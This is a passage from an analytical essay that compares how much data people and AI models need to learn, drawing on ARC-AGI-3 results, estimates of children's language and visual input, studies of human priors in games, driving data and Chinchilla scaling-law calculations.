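His reason is that a transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and nothing can go from a later layer back to an earlier one during that pass. In linear algebra, understanding eigenvectors requires some grasp of matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. If each idea takes a few layers to work out, the network runs out of layers before it reaches the harder ones. It then starts again on the next token with the same parameters and no better understanding of the subject. A student's brain, by contrast, changes during study, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week may be obvious in the fifth.

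One commenter objected that a model can write notes. It can turn the last layer's results into text that the first layer then reads, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. The model could write an explanation of matrices that suits its own way of processing text and build on it later. The stored results of processing that explanation would then do much the same job as changed parameters. Byrnes replied that such notes only add another page to the textbook. Even if the student sent her notes back in time to herself before she began, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

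The disagreement is therefore about whether any written explanation could teach a model a deep subject quickly enough for it to make progress. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at writing such explanations but thought reinforcement learning could teach a future model to do it, perhaps very inefficiently. Another commenter sided with Byrnes, thinking that compressing a long series of brain changes into about ten steps of forming new concepts was unlikely to work well. A third pointed to work by the company Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count that as real continual learning either, and it relies on a change of method rather than a larger model.

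Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes supported his prediction with observations of existing models, including the view among mathematicians that the models had not come up with useful new concepts. That evidence is now dated. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. A proof can be built from existing concepts, so this doesn't contradict Byrnes directly, but it makes it harder to believe that models can only do shallow work beyond their training text. Byrnes also says that his post makes a narrow point, and that readers shouldn't conclude from it that language models can't reach superintelligence.

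### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026, comes closer than most tests to measuring marginal efficiency. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people take.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* divides the human baseline for each level by the number of actions the system took, then squares the result. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. Only actions that affect the game are included, so private reasoning and the use of other software don't count. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A system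 that beats the baseline can score up to 115 per cent on a level, which can offset a slightly worse score on another.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, so a system that never finishes the last level can score at most 10/15, or 67 per cent. The final score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100 per cent.

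The baseline is stricter than "median" suggests because it counts only the people who completed each level, so a system that matches it is doing better than the average participant. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. In the records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. Every game had at least two people who completed it, but a typical player often didn't.

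At first, results on ARC-AGI-3 strongly supported the view that people learn differently from current models. Every frontier model scored below 1 per cent at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Scores were then measured against the second-best of ten players, but the later switch to the median raised them by only about half a percentage point. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

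Part of the problem was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when the surrounding software, or harness, kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

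ARC Prize has since reported results under two conditions. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The table combines the standard scores given by ARC Prize and by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the higher scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
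|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI could finish the games. Astra also made up a compact notation for each game and used notes written in it to plan many moves ahead. The rules were new to the model, so it evidently could build on its own notes, at least when the ideas were fairly simple.

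This is a serious problem for the claim that trained models always need far more experience than people to learn something new, since in these games they need less. Patel can answer that the score leaves out whatever practice on similar puzzles went into training, which is where he thinks the inefficiency lies. Players have submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games, so developers have had plenty of material to learn from. The jump from under 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent in four months could reflect targeted training as well as better general learning, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

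The test also barely addresses Byrnes's main claim. Its games have fixed rules and clear endings, and a person can finish one in a few minutes, so none requires a long series of concepts like those in linear algebra. A model also doesn't have to retain anything after a game ends. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field, was impressed by Astra's models of the games, but he says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust the ability is. ARC Prize plans to release a successor in early 2027 that will test whether systems can create new ideas, which should be closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

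A much smaller model provides stronger evidence about the effect of size. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder pruned and compressed to run on a single graphics processor. The system tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. No training took place on the test games. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, while GPT-5.5, which is probably several times larger even by the low estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters, had scored 0.43 per cent in May. The games and the harness were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but size can't explain such a large gap in the smaller model's favour. Frieder attributes the performance to many separate choices in design and training.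 The underlying network was still an ordinary language model, and its parameters stayed fixed while the system learned each game.

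## The case that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours of practice has already spent 16 years watching things move, with a brain that evolution shaped for seeing and moving. The LessWrong post about dissolving the gap argues that most of the difference between people and machines comes from comparing only the last stage of a person's learning, such as those 20 hours, with all of a machine's. A learner's prior is everything it brings to a task before seeing the task's data, whether built in or learned earlier. People start with a strong prior, so a few examples can settle whatever is still unknown, while a network that starts from random numbers has to learn everything from the data.

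If this is right, the gap may be far smaller than the factor of a million people often mention, and larger models would have less to make up.

### Counting words

The best counts of what small children hear come from recorders worn in a pocket. Researchers collected 3,213 recordings, each 12 hours long, from 329 families around Denver, and used software to estimate how many words adults spoke near the child. After the first few months, the average was about 12,600 words a day, and it barely changed as the children grew. At that rate, a child would hear 4.6 million words a year and about 55 million by the age of 12. The software leaves out television, other children and overlapping speech, and the children were too young to read, so the usual figure of 100 million words by early adolescence is reasonable. Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour is nearly twice the recorded rate, but it includes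 reading.

The amount of adult speech children hear varies a great deal between families. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, which used the same kind of recorder, 84 two-year-olds heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, with counts ranging from about 4,200 to about 34,400.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower bounds on how much language people take in. A child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A child in a quiet home hears about 100,000 a month, or 6 million by the same age. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week since childhood might reach 400 million. Frank points out that even the child who hears least can learn the rules of a new board game at school, so hearing a tenth as much language does not stop children from reasoning about new tasks.

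In 2023, when the largest known corpora held a few trillion tokens, Frank concluded that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so 100 million words come to roughly 130 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's corpus is about 250,000 times as large. Even Frank's keen reader has received about 60,000 times less language than DeepSeek-V4. The gap in words has grown since 2023 simply because developers use more text while children hear no more than they did.

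But developers also want their models to know far more than any person does. A frontier corpus covers law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, which no 12-year-old is expected to know. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a web corpus down to the concepts, facts and vocabulary that American schools teach by the end of fifth grade. They still had 88 billion tokens, about 700 times a 12-year-old's total. That is how much elementary material the filter found, and a model might need much less. Still, the result suggests that a large part of the factor of 250,000 comes from the wider range of knowledge that developers want models to have.

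Frank noted that the tests differ too, since researchers usually give language models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks and a lot of help. He expected a gap to remain even with fairer tests, because educated adults can pass most of the tests given to models despite having seen far less text.

### Counting what a child sees

Words are a small part of a child's experience. Most of what "cup" means to a toddler comes from seeing and holding cups, while a model trained on text alone can learn it only from other words. The best-known estimate of how much data the rest of a child's experience provides is Yann LeCun's, which Le (2025) sets out in *Model Distillation*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, so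 the two eyes deliver about 10^15 bytes in four years. The largest language models of the time were trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes each. A person would need 170,000 years to read that text, but on this count the child has taken in about 50 times as much data.

The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the rate for each fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured this rate in guinea pigs. They showed the retina videos of natural scenes, with motion that mimicked eye movements and moving objects, and recorded the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. The average rate was between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on cell type. LeCun's 10 bytes are 80 bits, so he overestimated the rate by a factor of about eight. The guinea pig's 100,000 fibres together carry about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has ten times as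 many fibres, so it would carry roughly 10 million bits a second, the speed of an early Ethernet connection.

The author of the LessWrong post redid LeCun's sum with the lower rate. Because both eyes see nearly the same scene, the second eye adds only 20 per cent. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so the total is

10^6 fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × (2 × 10^8) seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits,

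or about 300 terabytes. On the other side are 40 trillion tokens, about the most that developers of open models have reported. Each token holds about four characters, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character once we remove everything a good predictor could have guessed. The text therefore contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and the child has received 15 times as much. Carrying LeCun's own assumptions forward to the age of 12 would give 170 times.

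The figure of 15 is uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* collects measurements ranging from about 2 bits a second for rabbit cells that respond to flashing spots to 21 bits a second for one group of guinea pig cells. That range would put the ratio between about 3 and 30.

Redundancy is a bigger problem. Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent, but neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so the total counts some information more than once. A child also sees the same things repeatedly, such as the same bedroom for years. The figure for text excludes whatever a good predictor could have guessed, while the figure for vision includes almost all the repetition, which makes the child's share look too large.

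The answer depends even more on where along the visual pathway we measure. *The restless brain* gives rates for several points, from the light that lands on the retina to what a person is aware of seeing. In the table, we multiply each rate by 200 million seconds and compare the total with the same 40 trillion tokens.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text |
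|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 2 × 10^18 bits | 12,500 times more |
| Optic nerves, from the rates of Koch and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 15 times more |
| Leaving the retina, from *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 2 × 10^14 bits | about the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 2 × 10^12 bits | 80 times less |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or less | 2 × 10^10 bits | 8,000 times less |

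An early version of LeCun's argument depends heavily on where in the visual system the data is measured. According to *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), a three-year-old has had as much data as Meta's first Llama model if the child takes in at least 474,000 bits per waking second. The optic nerve carries far more than that, but the rate in the visual cortex is too low by a factor of nearly 50.

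LeCun answers the complaint about redundancy by arguing that networks need redundant data. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting one part of its input from another, which works only if the parts are related. A network can't learn anything from random noise, however many bits the noise contains. This is a good reason not to count only compressed bits, but it doesn't show how much a learner gains from a ten-thousandth view of the same bedroom.

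Patel accepts that sensory input counts but reaches a different answer. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would make DeepSeek's corpus about 30 to 3,000 times larger. That is a few dozen to a few thousand tokens per waking second over 18 years. Converting the optic nerve's output at four bits per token would give 3 million tokens a second, so Patel in effect assumes that nearly everything the eye sends is repetition.

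### Learners without sight or hearing

Patel's main objection to counting the senses is that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point in the comments on the LessWrong post and includes people who are both blind and deaf. He estimates, without having checked closely, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data that reaches the brain. If so, people born blind learn to talk, reason and hold down jobs with less than a hundredth of the sensory data that sighted people receive. A sighted child receives 15 times as much data as the text corpus contains, so a blind child would receive only about a seventh as much as the corpus contains.

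This is strong evidence against the idea that people need little text *because* they get so much video. It doesn't show that the senses are unimportant, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around a house and hears what happens when things fall, and a small amount of such experience may teach most of what matters about the physical world. The LessWrong post's author thinks that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position could roughly double the visual total, so a blind child would still have about half of a sighted child's data. Nobody has measured the data from these other senses well enough to tell whether the blind child's share is closer to a half or a hundredth.

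Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no count, and a child in a family that signs gets plenty of conversation through signing. Frank's lower bound is better evidence for the same conclusion because it shows how little language some hearing children get.

Byrnes adds that a fair count should include the images frontier models train on as well as their text. Including images would increase the models' total, perhaps by a lot.

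### What people bring to a new game

If the amount of sensory data doesn't explain the gap, the knowledge people have drawn from it might. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that knowledge helps by making some of it unusable. They built a simple platform game in which players must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile pink creature. A new group of 120 people played each version without instructions. With ordinary graphics, people finished in 1.8 minutes on average and died about three times.

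The researchers then redrew the game without changing its layout or rules. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, the average time rose to 4.3 minutes. Swapping the objects' meanings, so that coins and ice cream were deadly and fire was a ladder, raised it to 6.1 minutes. Making similar things look different raised it to 7.6 minutes, and hiding the real objects among dummy blocks on the platforms raised it to 7.7. Turning the game on its side or reversing the controls had less effect, with averages of about 3 minutes each.

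When all the visual cues about objects were hidden at once, people took 20 minutes and died 40 times. They explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The researchers more than doubled the pay because so many people gave up.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a bonus for curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one that people finished in about 3,000 actions and the agent in about 4 million. When they redrew the small game, people needed 6,500 actions and the agent still needed about 4 million. The agent slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. This is probably because its convolutional network applies the same detectors all over the screen, which builds in the assumption that similar things look alike.

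The experiment shows that much of a person's speed comes from knowing what ladders and keys are for, but people without those cues still needed far fewer actions than the agent. At 3,000 actions a minute, 20 minutes is about 60,000 actions, more than 60 times fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. The players still had some useful knowledge, including which way things fall, what the arrow keys do and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even after hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. Misleading cues may also have made people slower than a learner with no expectations. In another small game, 30 players went straight to a princess and missed hidden rewards, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

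In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried the opposite experiment by giving a machine some of the assumptions that people make. Their agent, EMPA, assumes that the world contains objects of different kinds, that some of them move or chase others, and that things happen when they touch. It writes possible rules for a game as short programs, keeps the ones that best fit what it has seen, and plans using the most probable one. When it hasn't learned what happens if two kinds of object touch, it explores to find out.

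This saves so much data because EMPA has far fewer possibilities to eliminate than a network that begins with millions of random parameters. With ten kinds of object, EMPA's language can describe about 3.6 × 10^37 different games, so identifying one takes only about 125 bits of information (log₂(3.6 × 10^37)). If each informative collision rules out at least half of the remaining games, 125 collisions are enough to identify the right one.

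Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed times the number of levels completed per step. EMPA came within a factor of ten of people on 79 games and beat them on about two-thirds. DDQN, a standard deep learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one puzzle about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two and never won the rest.

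EMPA had help that no person gets. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. The researchers also wrote its hypotheses in a subset of the language in which the games themselves are written, so its prior matched the test unusually well. They say it is an open question whether the approach would work in worlds that match the prior less closely.

One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that we can't conclude anything about deep learning from EMPA, because it isn't a neural network. Another replied that if a known algorithm matches people once it has their assumptions, then those assumptions account for most of its performance. The reply is partly right, because EMPA needed good assumptions to learn quickly. But it also needed good ways of using them. Removing its methods of exploring or planning made it fail on many games, even though its assumptions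 about objects were unchanged.

### Evolution and the genome

People must have learned some of what they know about objects, and some of it may be inborn. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the researchers behind EMPA, says that people are "intelligent from the start" while AI can begin very dumb and become very smart. Dubey and colleagues noticed that the knowledge their players struggled most without appears earliest in life. Babies seem to expect objects to hold together and move as wholes by two months and to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise particular objects quickly until 18 months or later. Knowledge that appears early isn't necessarily inborn, because a two-month-old has already had hundreds of hours to look around.

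Supporters of the priors view sometimes call evolution the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2 per cent coding for proteins. Its capacity is actually about 750 megabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs has four possible values, or two bits. Storing just one bit for each synapse in a brain with 100 trillion would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network's parameters. At four bits per token, it could hold the information in about 1.5 billion tokens of text, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's training corpus.

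But a useful prior can be very short. EMPA has only 14 kinds of interaction between objects built in, and a description of them would fit on a page. The genome has ample room for a few ideas like these, along with rules for wiring the brain and the inborn drives that Marblestone emphasises. Even if these are compact, they could have taken an enormous number of lifetimes to evolve. So Patel's calculation rules out evolution as a store of facts, but evolution could still have produced a better way to learn.

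That concession helps Patel more than it helps his opponents, because adding parameters doesn't supply learning rules or drives. The LessWrong post's author accepts part of this and expects that developers will have to use considerable computation to find some substitute for those drives.

Experiments that train a network on what a child sees and hears suggest that the first stage of language learning needs little inborn knowledge. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes a simple network trained on frames from a camera on one child's head and transcripts of the speech around the child. The recordings held about 250,000 words, only about three weeks of speech at the Denver rate. The network had no built-in knowledge of language but still learned to match some words with objects. In Science News's *How do babies learn words?*,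 an outside scientist said that infants may not need many specialised mechanisms to start learning words.

*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Kuznetsova-Fantoni, 2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which researchers trained a network on audio from infants' first thousand days. The network started with no knowledge of language, discovered the speech sounds of English and learned thousands of words. Its vocabulary grew about as fast as the children's. The gap largely disappeared when the network and the children had roughly the same data. However, the network relied on reviewing past recordings at the end of each training day, and learning words is very different from reasoning about a new board game.

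### Driving, counted both ways

The choice of what to count makes the most difference in the driving example. Customers have driven 10 billion miles with Tesla's software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 17 million times the 20 hours of practice that Patel assumes for a teenager. If we count the teenager's whole waking life as preparation, the human total rises to about 88,000 hours and the ratio falls to around 3,800. Patel does the same calculation and puts the remaining gap at three to four orders of magnitude.

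Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver. That took 6.7 million hours, only about 75 times as many as a teenager has lived. Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would raise the ratio into the hundreds or thousands.

Miles driven are a poor measure of data needed, though. Most of a fleet's miles are uneventful, and a company doesn't have to train on all of them. Companies also collect data to cover rare events, and would do so even if their networks learned as fast as people do. On the other hand, 88,000 hours overstates the teenager's preparation, because most of that time had little bearing on driving. The network also benefits from earlier training, since Waymo's simulator is based on Genie 3, a large Google DeepMind model that had already learned how scenes look and move.

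The other unequal comparison is in size, because the network in a Tesla has to be small enough to fit in the car. A network that small should need more data than a large one, and at some point more miles of driving data will stop helping because the network can't hold any more.

The limited memory of a car's computer is a better explanation for the limit on how well the car can drive than for the amount of data its training requires. A company short of data could train a huge network in a data centre, where memory is no obstacle, and use it to teach the car's smaller network with as many examples as the company wanted. If larger networks needed sufficiently less data, this approach would already look attractive. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has shown a large driving network that learned from close to a human amount of experience, though perhaps nobody has tried one that is large enough.

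### How large the gap is

The table lists these counts. The text rows use DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens unless otherwise noted, and the vision rows use 40 trillion.

The figures near a million compare a specialised part of human learning, or language alone, with everything a machine receives, so they are poor estimates of how much faster people learn. The rows that show no gap are also flawed, because one counts raw visual data that blind people do without and another gives the machine a hand-written prior. The fairer comparisons mostly put the gap between about 50 and a few thousand. That is still large, but larger models would have a far better chance of closing a gap of 100 than one of a million.

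| What counts as data | Person | Machine | Machine's data as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language by age 5, quiet home | 6 million words | 33 trillion tokens | 4 million |
| Language by age 12 | 100 million words | 33 trillion tokens | 250,000 |
| Language by age 20, keen reader | 400 million words | 33 trillion tokens | 60,000 |
| Language by age 12, elementary material only | 100 million words | 88 billion tokens | 700 |
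| All senses by adulthood, Patel's estimate | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | 33 trillion tokens | 30 to 3,000 |
| Vision by age 12, at the optic nerve | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 1/15 |
| Vision by age 12, at the visual cortex | 2 × 10^12 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 80 |
| Small platform game, normal graphics | 3,000 actions | 4 million actions | 1,300 |
| Platform game, object cues hidden | about 60,000 actions | 4 million actions, in an easier game | more than 60 |
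| 90 simple games, machine given human-like priors | a few hundred steps | a few hundred steps | 0.1 to 10 in most games |
| Driving practice only, Tesla | 20 hours | 330 million hours | 17 million |
| Driving plus 16 years of life, Tesla | 88,000 hours | 330 million hours | 3,800 |
| Driving plus 16 years of life, Waymo's road miles | 88,000 hours | 6.7 million hours | 75 |

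## How much data unlimited size could save under the scaling laws

Even the fairer comparisons suggest that machines need between 50 and a few thousand times more data than people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that size can't account for a gap like that. He estimates that a compute-optimal model would need about ten times less text to reach the same loss if it had infinitely many parameters. He puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

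Patel doesn't show his calculation, but it takes only a few lines of algebra. We calculated the savings and predicted losses below from published constants.

### The saving from a compute-optimal start

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their 400 training runs in one formula, usually called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted to the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having too little text. Enlarging the model shrinks the size term towards zero but leaves the data term unchanged, so the formula limits how much text a larger model can save.

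The published constants have a problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and that small change inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants. The refitted formula is

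L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.081, the data term is 0.075, and the predicted loss is 1.97. If the model were infinitely large, the size term would vanish, and the data term could rise to 0.157 without increasing the loss. The data term reaches that value at 188 billion tokens, so an infinitely large model would need 7.4 times less data.

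A finite model could achieve most of this saving. By the same formula, a model ten times the size of Chinchilla could match Chinchilla's performance with 3.6 times less text, and one with 100 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, could do so with 6.6 times less.

The general result comes from asking what makes a model compute-optimal. Training computation is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1 per cent larger must train on 1 per cent less text. The size term then falls by α per cent of its value, and the data term rises by β per cent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

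α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. When the size term vanishes, the data term can grow by that factor. Since it is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of text can shrink by

saving = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This gives 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the refit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, a different web corpus, and set both exponents to 0.353, which also gives 7.1.

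The saving is the same at every scale and doesn't depend on A or B, which helps because Besiroglu and colleagues could estimate B only very roughly. If we move either exponent in their refit by its standard error, the saving stays between 6.6 and 7.8. The starting point of about 20 tokens per parameter is also fairly secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found discrepancies in the original parameter counts, but the best ratio stayed about the same whichever way it counted them.

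Patel's "about ten" therefore slightly overstates the saving from size. He also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the algebra supports this. For any given α, the saving grows as β approaches zero but can't exceed e^(1/α), which is about 18 for the refit. A 1,000-fold saving would require α below 0.145, but the lowest α in the fits compared here is 0.27.

Suppose a developer trained a dense model compute-optimally on 33 trillion tokens, the amount used for DeepSeek-V4. A model of unlimited size would need about 4.6 trillion tokens to match its performance, still 23,000 times Patel's figure for childhood language exposure.

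### Starting from an overtrained model

Patel's calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, so it doesn't apply to overtrained models such as Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the refit, that model's size term is 0.173 and its data term is 0.032, so most of its avoidable loss comes from its small size. An infinitely large model could reach the same loss with 90 billion tokens, about 166 times less data.

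The saving is 78 with the published constants and 55 with the rounded exponents. These estimates differ so much because A and B no longer cancel when the starting point isn't compute-optimal.

Most of the 55- to 166-fold saving doesn't require an enormous model, though the total looks much better for the size argument because it overlaps with the lower end of the fairer estimates of the human advantage. According to the refit, an ordinary model with 34 billion parameters could reach the same loss with 645 billion tokens. It would need 23 times less text than the Llama model and less than a fifth of the training computation. Increasing its size to infinity would save the remaining factor of 7 in text. The total is large mostly because developers use so much extra text to keep the model small.

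The calculation also has a modest target. It shows how much text a model of unlimited size would need to match an 8-billion-parameter model, which falls far short of a frontier model or a person.

Overtraining still matters when comparing people with particular machines, such as the small networks in self-driving cars. The amount of data a small model used does not show how much its method needs.

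### Unlimited size on a childhood's text

We can also estimate the loss of an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens of text. The size term vanishes, so the loss is E + B/D^β. This is about 3.6 with the published constants, 3.5 with the unrounded versions and 3.7 with the refit. The same formulas give Chinchilla a loss of between 1.9 and 2.0.

A model with a loss of 3.6 typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 37, compared with about 1 in 7 at Chinchilla's loss. Under the refit, the infinitely large model would do no better than a compute-optimal model with 54 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. That is close to the size of the smallest models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

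This would nearly rule out closing the gap through size alone, but the formula is least reliable here. The original runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens, so 200 million tokens is one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount tested. The largest model had 16 billion parameters, and the brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses.

Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula's loss grows without limit as the amount of training text shrinks. With a single token of training text, the refit predicts a loss of more than 2,000. A model that has learned nothing and guesses evenly among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.8. The formula therefore has the wrong shape when data is very scarce, though its prediction for 200 million tokens isn't absurd like this.

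Bryant adds that the formula can't represent overfitting and doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also notes that the Chinchilla law assumes a model sees each piece of text exactly once. The predicted loss of 3.6 therefore applies to a network that sees a childhood's worth of language once. Training for several passes with suitable regularisation, as Kim and colleagues did, should give a lower loss.

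Besiroglu and colleagues also excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit. Some of these had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models trained with similar computation, and the reason is unclear. A network with 100 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens would have far fewer tokens per parameter, only 0.000002. Five runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that very large models, trained in the ordinary way, would do better than the formula predicts when data is scarce.

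### Formulas in which size and data interact

Under the Chinchilla law, a given increase in size lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model has a million tokens or a trillion. The older formula of Kaplan and colleagues doesn't assume this:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

It adds a size term to a data term and then raises the total to a small power, so the benefit of one depends on the other. Two models have the same loss whenever their totals are equal, and the outer power therefore doesn't affect the saving. The earlier derivation still works with the exponents of the two terms, which are α_N/α_D for size and 1 for data, and it gives a saving of 1 + α_D/α_N. With the fitted values α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103, the saving is about 2.4.

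This result looks far worse for larger models than the Chinchilla result, but much of the difference comes from the size of the model we start with. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the best model for 1.4 trillion tokens has about 1.3 trillion parameters, so a compute-optimal model is already very large for the amount of text it sees. If we start from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, the same formula gives a data saving of a factor of about 13. The compute-optimal starting size is only approximate, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted this formula to models trained until they stopped improving, which can take several passes over the text.

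A cleaner test is to fit both kinds of formula to the same runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, did this with a formula that turns the Chinchilla law into a special case:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this formula is the Chinchilla law. When k is less than 1, extra parameters help more if the model also has more text. Videau and colleagues trained 134 models of up to 4.9 billion parameters and found that k was about 0.31. They then used both formulas to predict the loss of three larger runs kept out of the fit. The Chinchilla law's predictions were off by 5.2 per cent on average, and the new formula's by 0.7 per cent.

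On these runs, the Chinchilla law implies that an infinitely large model would need 8.1 times less data, while the better-fitting formula implies only 2.7 times less. The starting point doesn't explain the difference this time, because both fits give a best ratio of very roughly 15 to 35 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters. On Farseer, another group's set of 404 runs, the saving falls from a factor of 14 under the Chinchilla law to 7.7 under the better-fitting formula.

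The interaction is weaker in the original Chinchilla measurements, where k is much closer to 1 and the two formulas are about equally accurate. Patel's figure may therefore be about right for models like those of Hoffmann and colleagues, but several times too high for others.

### SoftQ and the penalty for scarce data

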